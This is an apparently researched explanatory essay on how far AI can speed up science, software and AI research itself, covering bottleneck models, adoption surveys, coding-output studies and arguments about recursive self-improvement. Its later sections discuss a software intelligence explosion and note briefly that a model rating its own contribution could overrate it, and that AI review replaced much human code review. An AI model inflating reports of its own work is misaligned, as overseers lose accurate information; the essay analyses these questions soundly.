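A value of −1 for teams means that a team's performance depends on the harmonic average of its members' abilities, so weaker members hold it back more than stronger ones lift it. If two researchers have abilities of 1 and 9, their harmonic average is 1.8, while their ordinary average is 5. Jones acknowledges that the study varied people, not machines, but says the same principles apply. That is a large extrapolation, because two colleagues may differ several times over in ability, while the examples above make machines 100 times better. The estimate also comes from people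 working together, and a slow colleague can get help from a faster one in ways that a slow chemical reaction can't.

The forecast for the mathematical field is much less certain than the one for the laboratory field, because it depends more on the exact value of *θ*. With weaker bottlenecks (*θ* = −0.5), the gain from AI 100 times better would be about 119 in the mathematical field and 4.9 in the laboratory field. With stronger bottlenecks (*θ* = −3), the gains would be about 26 and 2.4. The laboratory field stays slow in every case because people still do three-quarters of their old tasks.

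Jones also points to tasks that machines already do far better than people. Inverting the matrix for one large regression (a common statistical method) would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. But economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly that much faster. Telescopes and microscopes show far more than the naked eye can see, and AlphaFold greatly sped up one part of drug design but did not speed up the whole process very much.

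These examples are good evidence that huge gains on a single task don't carry over to a whole field. They are less useful for estimating *θ*, because nobody knows how fast economics would have moved without computers. The tasks also changed, because economists not only ran their old regressions faster but also started to ask questions that nobody would have tried to answer by hand.

### When AI changes the tasks

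Jones's formula works with a fixed set of tasks, but AI can remove the need for some of them, as AlphaFold did for many experiments on protein shapes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes AI moving in 2025 from improving single steps towards replacing whole scientific workflows, with weather prediction as one example. An AI weather model learns from past weather and can produce a forecast without the lengthy physical simulation that forecasters used before, though it still needs observations of current weather.

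New tools can also add human tasks. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed important parts of the work but people still do much of it. The checking that scientists complain about in both surveys is partly a new task. So a model with fixed tasks could overestimate or underestimate how much faster a field can go.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, combine tasks in a way much more favourable to AI. They divide research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing) and multiply the stages' productivities. If AI makes one stage 100 times as productive, research as a whole becomes 100 times as productive. With a harmonic average of four equally important stages, it would become only 1.33 times as productive.

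Multiplication makes sense when a stage improves the quality of what it passes on. If AI's designs are twice as likely to work, the same number of tests produces twice as many successes, even though testing is no faster. But if one design in 20 works today, perfect designs would make testing 20 times as productive, and after that only faster or cheaper tests would help. A harmonic average makes more sense when AI only saves time on a stage, since time saved on designs doesn't shorten the tests.

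The relative size of these effects probably differs between fields. A laboratory whose tests rarely succeed could gain a lot from a good way of predicting which ones will, even without testing any faster. The scientists in OpenAI's survey expect some of both effects. 智东西 reports that 52 percent of the reasons they gave for expecting faster discovery were about finishing research tasks sooner, 23 percent about finding more promising problems and 14 percent about exploring a wider range of questions.

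Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment remains necessary in at least some stages, particularly where data is scarce. They note that experiments and clinical trials could keep overall gains small for a long time, and they don't conclude that AI will cause explosive growth in science. In their model, an unproductive stage lowers the productivity of the whole process but doesn't limit how much the other stages can add.

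### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei raises the same question in a passage that Jones quotes at the start of his paper. He proposes that people talk about "the marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and look for the other factors that become limiting when intelligence is very high.

In Jones's model, when machines improve slightly, the percentage gain in a field's progress equals the percentage improvement multiplied by machines' share of spending. If that share is a third, machines that are 1 percent better make the field about a third of a percent faster. The gains shrink as machines improve. With *θ* at −1 and no new tasks automated, the first doubling of machines' ability makes the field 23 percent faster, while a doubling from 100 to 200 times today's ability adds less than 3 percent.

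Agrawal and colleagues quote Amodei's forecast for biology and medicine, which starts when what he calls powerful AI arrives. He describes such AI as a country of geniuses in a data center, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

Taken literally, his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years means a speedup of between 5 times (50 years in 10) and 20 times (100 years in 5). In Jones's formula, with *θ* at −1 and AI 100 times better, AI would have to take over 40 percent of biologists' tasks for a fivefold speedup, about 61 percent for a tenfold one, and 75 percent for a twentyfold one. So fairly strong bottlenecks don't rule out the forecast, as long as AI can take over most of the work.

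A tenfold speedup is much harder to reach under less generous assumptions. If half of today's machine tasks don't improve, AI has to take over about 84 percent of the human tasks. If extra people also can't speed up the remaining work, AI has to take over even more.

Another difficulty with Amodei's comparison is that research effort in biology would have grown even without AI. In Jones's equations, the level a field reaches depends on its accumulated research effort. If that effort would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, the next century would contain about 310 years of research at today's level, and the next ten years about 11. Fitting that century into ten years would therefore take a speedup of nearly 30 times. If half of the machine tasks stayed unchanged, AI that was 100 times better would speed research up only about 21 times, even if it took over every human task.

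In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that the other factors will hold intelligence back at first, but that intelligence will increasingly find ways around them. He also thinks that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of widely useful discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that AI could make such discoveries far more often.

The best argument against applying Jones's formula to biology is that a new method can replace a slow experiment or speed up thousands of others, as cheap gene sequencing did. But somebody has to develop and test the method in a laboratory first, and that work faces today's bottlenecks. Agrawal and colleagues think it reasonable to discount the forecasts of AI companies' chief executives, because they may be too optimistic and optimism helps them raise money.

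James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. For a tenfold gain in biology, better robotics and instruments probably matter more than smarter AI. In the laboratory field above, where half of the machine tasks stay unchanged, AI that is 100 times better gives a gain of 2.1. Making that AI another 100 times better raises the gain only to 2.2, while making the unchanged equipment 100 times better raises it to 3.4.

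## Which industries automate first?

Like laboratories with more ideas than they can test, companies can produce work with AI faster than they can check it. AI can draft a contract or write a program in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether it is good enough to use. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of automation on the difference between doing a task and checking the result. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most kinds of human work.) They argue that having AI do a task gets cheaper as computing power grows, while the cost of checking it depends on people's time and experience, which grow slowly if at all.

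### Two costs and four zones

The simplest version of the model lines up all tasks from the easiest to automate (0) to the hardest (1). For a task at position *i*:

cost to automate = *i* / *K*

cost to check = *w* × *t* / *S*

*K* is computing power, including the knowledge that AI can draw on. *w* is the wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t* is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good. This time can range from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for venture capital investments.

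AI is worth using when automating a task costs less than the wage. A firm can afford checking when it costs less than *B*, the most the firm would pay for it. Doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks worth automating, for example from 30 to 60 percent, up to a limit of 100 percent, but doesn't change the cost of checking.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose these shares are 60 and 50 percent, and 35 percent of tasks belong to both groups. The gap is only 10 points, but 25 percent of tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues say that this 25 percent is what creates the risk, and that the gap itself can even be negative. The example divides work into four zones:

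- Safe industrial zone (35 percent): cheap to automate and affordable to check, such as calculating a payroll.
- Runaway risk zone (25 percent): cheap to automate but too expensive to check, such as running an investment fund that earns steady profits while building up a risk that only a crash will reveal.
- Human artisan zone (15 percent): hard to automate but affordable to check, such as mending a pipe, since the customer can see whether it still leaks.
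- Pure tacit zone (25 percent): hard to automate and too expensive to check, such as setting a company's long-term strategy.

The fund is Catalini and colleagues' own example, and the other three are illustrations.

Firms still have a reason to use AI in the runaway risk zone, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the damage. So the theory predicts that adoption starts where checking is quick, and that competition then pushes it into work that nobody checks properly. The theory is therefore hard to refute with adoption figures alone, since heavy use of AI in a hard-to-check industry could also count as support.

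The theory has two other weaknesses. In the model, an automated check, such as a software test, counts as part of doing the task. This makes the checking left for people hard to automate by definition, so the conclusion that human checking is the bottleneck is partly built in. The model's cost of automation also leaves out robots and other equipment, so taken literally, the model implies that enough computing power would automate plumbing without better machines.

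The economist Daron Acemoglu had earlier divided tasks into easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn ones. As Catalini and colleagues summarize it, hard-to-learn tasks depend on many details of the situation and have no objective measure of success that AI could learn from. Acemoglu's examples include finding the cause of a persistent cough. He expects such tasks to be hard to automate, which is partly why he forecasts small gains from AI. Catalini and colleagues think that AI may do them cheaply and plausibly enough for firms to use it, even when nobody can tell whether the work is good. Their view suggests that a field like law would adopt AI quickly and with hidden errors, rather than slowly, as Acemoglu's view suggests.

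### Where businesses and workers use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, puts the figure at 18 percent of firms around the start of that period, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

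Information (which includes software and publishing), professional services, education and finance lead in AI use by a wide margin, according to national Census data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Agriculture, transportation and construction lag, and manufacturing is in the lower half. Your AI Reference (2026), an unofficial website that summarizes the Census figures, puts AI use at 39.7 percent in information and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance.

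These figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if it used AI only once in the past two weeks. Use was also highest in finance and professional services in a separate survey of workers, charted in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). It grew fastest in manufacturing, though a sector that starts low can grow quickly and still be behind. Comparisons with older Census figures are also risky, because the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

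The best-known source on individual occupations is the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET, the US government's list of the tasks in each occupation. In its first report, from February 2025, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for about 37 percent of conversations, although they employ about 3 percent of American workers. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) found that use was also uneven between tasks. The median task accounted for 0.006 percent of conversations and the most common one for nearly 5 percent, about 800 times as much.

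Claude's users are not typical workers, and programmers are probably overrepresented. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) studied instructions published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that tell AI agents how to do particular jobs. Most came from technically skilled early adopters, but the tasks covered nearly the full range of occupations. So in almost every kind of office work, a few people are already trying to automate tasks, even where most of their colleagues aren't.

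AI's ability doesn't explain this pattern very well. OpenAI's GDPval evaluation gives AI tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compare its work with an expert's without knowing which is which. In the results OpenAI published in September 2025, the professionals rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's on nearly half of the tasks. A few months later, more than four in five American firms still told the Census Bureau that they didn't use AI. However, GDPval's tasks come with the background material the AI needs, which somebody in a real office has to collect first.

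### Does checkability predict adoption?

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimated how feasible it would be to train AI on each occupation's tasks by reinforcement learning. A language model scored almost 18,000 tasks. Any task that needs a human body got zero. The others got ratings from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how clearly someone can verify success, whether software can simulate the setting and how quickly feedback arrives. The average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, gives these scores for groups of occupations:

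| Occupations | Training feasibility |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 56.1 |
| Office and administrative support | 53.2 |
| Business and financial | 50.4 |
| Installation and maintenance | 11.7 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 11.0 |
| Construction | 7.6 |

This ranking closely matches the order in which sectors have adopted AI, but the match is weak evidence that checkability drives adoption. Construction scores low because most of its work is physical, even though some of it is easy to check, such as whether a wall is straight. The eight ratings also tend to rise and fall together, and a single common factor explains 69 percent of their variation. Work that is easy to check is usually also digital and easy to simulate, so we can't tell from the match which of these features matters.

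Education is a better test because much of its work is digital but hard to check. Nelson chose teaching as his example of work whose results are hard to measure, yet education is among the leading sectors in AI use. Professional services also lead, though nobody can quickly grade most legal arguments. Much of the work in both sectors consists of reading and writing on a computer, so digitization predicts their high adoption better than checkability does.

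Supporters of the checkability theory can reasonably reply that a teacher who asks AI for a worksheet can read it through in a minute, even if nobody will know for years whether the pupils learned more from it. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* lists the early uses of AI as summarizing text, generating images and writing code, all of which a user can look over quickly. But if a quick look is enough, most office work counts as checkable, and the theory's prediction is almost the same as one based on digitization.

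In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) scored more than 19,000 tasks by how much they involve producing a first version of something, as opposed to judging whether it is right. He found only weak evidence that occupations that mostly produce had lost jobs faster in sectors that use more AI, and he couldn't separate a sector's use of AI from its use of software in general. White-collar occupations that mostly produce have also grown more slowly than others in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022, so recent employment figures alone could make a much older trend look like an effect of AI.

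Pay, regulation and liability don't clearly predict which industries automate first either. Automation saves more where wages are high, which fits finance and information but education less well. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear relationship between an occupation's average salary and how feasible it is to train AI for it, after allowing for seniority. Finance is heavily regulated and still among the leaders, so regulation alone doesn't keep AI out. Regulation may have more effect on what AI is allowed to do unsupervised, which the Census question doesn't measure.

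In Catalini and colleagues' model, stricter liability makes firms willing to pay more for checking, so it increases the share of AI work that someone has properly checked. It could also discourage some firms from using AI at all.

Firm size seems to matter about as much as many of these factors. Your AI Reference puts AI use at 37 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and less than 20 percent for those with four or fewer. A large firm can spread the cost of setting up AI over many more invoices, even though each invoice is no easier to check.

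Digitization probably matters more for where people use AI at all, and checkability for how much of the work they can hand over. This is more a judgment than a finding, because none of these studies tests all the explanations against each other. Some occupations could provide a good test in the next few years. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on training feasibility but low on older measures of exposure to language models, because their work has clear outcomes and involves little text. Chief executives and musicians show the opposite pattern, with low training feasibility and high exposure. If AI takes over more of the operators' work than the executives', that would support the checkability explanation.

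### Software writes faster than it ships

Software is the best-measured case, because developers' tools record almost every step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Autocomplete, which suggests the next bit of code, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 percent. The increase was about 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180 percent with agents that also work on their own.

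The gains shrank at each later stage of production:

| Measure | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, because people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This corresponds to a *θ* of −3 in Jones's terms, a much stronger bottleneck than the −1 he usually assumes. If both inputs mattered equally and human effort stayed fixed, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

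The 180 percent figure is an average of each developer's percentage gain, so it doesn't mean that total output nearly tripled. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent but total output rises by only 11 percent. In the data, percentage gains were larger for less active developers. With agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter made 217 percent more commits and the most active quarter 62 percent more.

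The figure for releases leaves out most developers, because they had published no releases before adopting AI. It may also understate the gain, since a release may contain more than it used to. And the data miss most software that companies write for their own use.

App store data help check whether any of this reaches customers. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, slightly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. If finding users is the main obstacle, faster reviewing won't help much.

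### Who checks the code at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling finished pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so its gains are probably larger than most firms could expect.

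The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would probably have happened without AI. In their main estimate, which compares developers within the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase came gradually as developers used the tools more. Two other methods put the average effect at 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

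The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Data on the company's reviewers provide a rare direct test of Catalini and colleagues' claim that human checking can't keep up. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, and the number of reviewers by only 1.5. The share of pull requests that got a review with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 percent to about 21 percent. If each reviewer had kept writing the same number of those reviews, the share would have fallen to about 19 percent (39 × 1.5/3.1), so careful human checking grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers.

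The company made up the difference with AI reviewers and quick approvals. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors. So far there is little sign of harm. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But He and colleagues had no data on outages, security or how hard the code will be to maintain, where the theory predicts hidden damage.

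Even within this one company, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be what caused the difference. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that coding agents were already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects, and that agents had written a large proportion of those projects almost entirely. A bank with decades-old software may therefore gain much less than a start-up, even if both use the same AI for the same kind of work.

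### Robots and physical work

Automating physical work such as bricklaying takes robots as well as language models. About 44 percent of the tasks that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored need a human body, including every task in 47 occupations, such as dishwashers and stonemasons.

Most commercial robots do a narrow job in a place that people have arranged for them. Robot arms in factories weld car bodies, apply paint, and load machines. Robots in warehouses carry shelves and sort parcels. Driverless taxis work in a less controlled setting, but only in areas that their operators have mapped and tested.

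Factories automate first partly because they repeat the same task so often. If setting up a robot for one job costs $200,000, that is 40 cents a part when spread over 500,000 identical parts, but $10,000 a house when spread over 20 houses, and the robot may need new instructions for each house. Factories also meet Karpathy's conditions for practice unusually well, because every new part is a fresh start, the line makes thousands of attempts a day, and a camera or force sensor can score each attempt within seconds.

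Construction is hard to automate because the site changes every day as the building goes up, and some mistakes take months to show. A badly sealed wall, for example, may not leak until the first winter. Care work is even harder to automate because patients move, differ from one another and can get hurt if a robot makes a mistake, so it can't safely learn by trial and error on them. Patients also need another person's company, so human labor is part of the service itself, as in Baumol's example of a horn quintet. Builders can avoid some of the obstacles in construction by making wall panels or whole bathrooms in a factory and assembling them on site, which turns part of construction into manufacturing.

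Physical industries may automate their control rooms before their manual work. Sensors already record what happens in power and gas plants, and engineers can simulate much of it, so Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give plant operators high scores. Their index measures only whether AI can feasibly be trained to do a job. A company might train a good AI operator and still keep a person in charge, because one mistake could black out a city.

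Independent figures on robots are scarce. The most widely quoted count comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association that collects data from robot makers. It counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China. The count is probably a fair guide to how many robots companies bought, but it doesn't measure how much work the robots do. Claims about humanoid robots need more caution, because they mostly come from the companies that make or buy them, and a robot in a demonstration or trial may do very little commercial work.

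The Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve have no commercial interest in robots, but the surveys they report measure AI use, not automation as a whole. A carmaker with a thousand conventional welding robots may not count as an AI user, but it would if its marketing department used a chatbot. Manufacturing's place in the lower half of the Census ranking is therefore very weak evidence of how automated its factories are.

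## Is AI research itself the first loop to close?

Most AI research, unlike bricklaying or nursing, happens on computers. A researcher changes some training code, trains a small model and runs a program that scores how well the model predicts text. AI agents can already repeat this cycle by themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such experiments. In one, the company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model, and reported that they beat the human baseline.

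The results of AI research also improve the AI that does the research, which is rarely true of a new theorem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the endpoint of this process "recursive self-improvement", where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet reached that point.

### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

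Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, argue that AI progress could accelerate sharply even if nobody added a single chip. Their argument goes like this:

1. AI improves through more computing power (compute) and through better software, which includes training methods, model designs, data and the tools around a model.
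2. Software already improves fast. Between 2012 and 2017, the compute needed to run image recognition at a fixed level fell to an eighteenth, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.
3. At some point AI will be able to do everything that remote researchers at the leading AI companies do.
4. Existing chips could then run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so software would improve much faster.
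5. Better software makes these researchers more capable or cheaper to run, so research effort grows without new chips.
6. If this growth outweighs the rising difficulty of finding improvements, each advance comes sooner than the last.

Whether it does outweigh it depends on a number usually called *r*, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If software efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles, *r* is 2. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort grows in step with software efficiency. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and that doubling the researchers at any moment doubles the speed of progress. A simple growth model then gives these results:

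| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 5 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | 3 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 20 months |

Only values above 1 produce a software intelligence explosion, but a value slightly below 1 would still bring very large changes within a decade or so.

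Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. They conclude that *r* is probably above 1 and that the first AI systems able to automate all AI research could lead to dramatically better ones within months.

The data don't determine *r* nearly that precisely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year, for the first stage of training in small models, to 10 times a year for the whole process. They assume that research effort has tripled each year, so *r* could be anything from about 0.4 to 2.1, which covers almost the whole table. Their preferred estimate, a threefold improvement a year, gives an *r* of exactly 1.

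### Experiments need chips and time

In the table, researchers are the only scarce input, but they also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent went to final training runs. If AI came up with a hundred times as many ideas, OpenAI could not test them all on the same chips, just as the laboratory with 24 ideas a month can test only 10.

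Eth and Davidson accept that this would slow progress, but they expect more efficient algorithms to make experiments cheaper too, so that the same chips could run more of them every year. This works well if small, cheap experiments are a good guide to large models. There is evidence that they often aren't, because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

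*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and *T* is the compute used for training. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers then raise *A* to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until someone buys more chips.

Researchers still don't know how far extra thinking can make up for missing compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the best-known attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between the two, but Cunningham and colleagues (including Whitfill and Wu) consider it inconclusive.

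Training a leading model can also take months. If training continues to take three months, a company can train at most four generations a year, one after another, however many researchers it has. Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient algorithms could shorten the runs. But a developer who doubles efficiency must choose between training the same model in half the time and training a better one in the same time. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, don't require a new training run.

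### A million researchers on one project

Progress might hit a limit even with plenty of chips. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many robots, but two research teams that do the same work find the same idea, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models leave this out by assuming that any number of researchers can split up the work.

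Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, sees two obstacles to splitting AI research into parallel work. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but don't make each run shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. He calls whatever helps with this "parallelization technology". In his model, the amount of useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to coordinate them, so a company that can coordinate only 30,000 agents would gain nothing from adding a million more.

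The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how fast coordination improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

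Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is right, but he still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI agents should be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every log and result. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period, to find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

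Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. We don't know how many were repeating work another agent had already done.

### Two rejected papers

It is easy to score a small training run but much harder to score the choice of what to study. Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, more money for chips, and internet access. The agents could not find the answers online because the papers weren't public. The original authors then graded the results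 as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was not the problem. The agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered this part of an advance survey had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. (People stepped in to patch one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.)

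The agents' judgment was much weaker. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors', but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours or so.

The agents could also ask a separate AI reviewer for reviews. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. But if AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them as verifiers to train models to do better research, which might remove this obstacle quite quickly.

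Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but companies have released stronger models since. Some evidence also suggests that AI is getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's test of its own models, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

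A bigger uncertainty is how much judgment of this kind AI companies need. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work on leading models is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores. If most of it is improving scores, agents with poor judgment could still greatly speed up AI progress.

### What share of the work does AI lead?

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

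Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-produced work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the figure. The rise may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because steady progress can carry many tasks over a threshold at about the same time.

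The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up the work overall. By Amdahl's law, doing 26 percent of the work instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller, since people still supervise that 26 percent, or larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest.

OpenAI said in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The definition leaves out what the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments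 did badly, which was deciding how to attack an open question. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Twice as fast, on some tasks

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's range for the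 true figure is wider, from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of it to AI but calls this figure uncertain. If the figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

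In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, but even if the figure were accurate, it wouldn't contradict the smaller overall gain. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.85 times as fast.

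The 1.9 estimate also calls for caution. An earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. Infobae reports METR's warnings that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders also can't examine a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

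Some people expect much more acceleration soon. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR did not see evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this, and its view changed several times during the assessment. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training.

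A rising benchmark score could also reflect only a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could stall if training a model depends on two processes and AI can improve only one. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in most other work. The loop needs only the narrow skills, so AI could rapidly get better at optimizing itself while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check.

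### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

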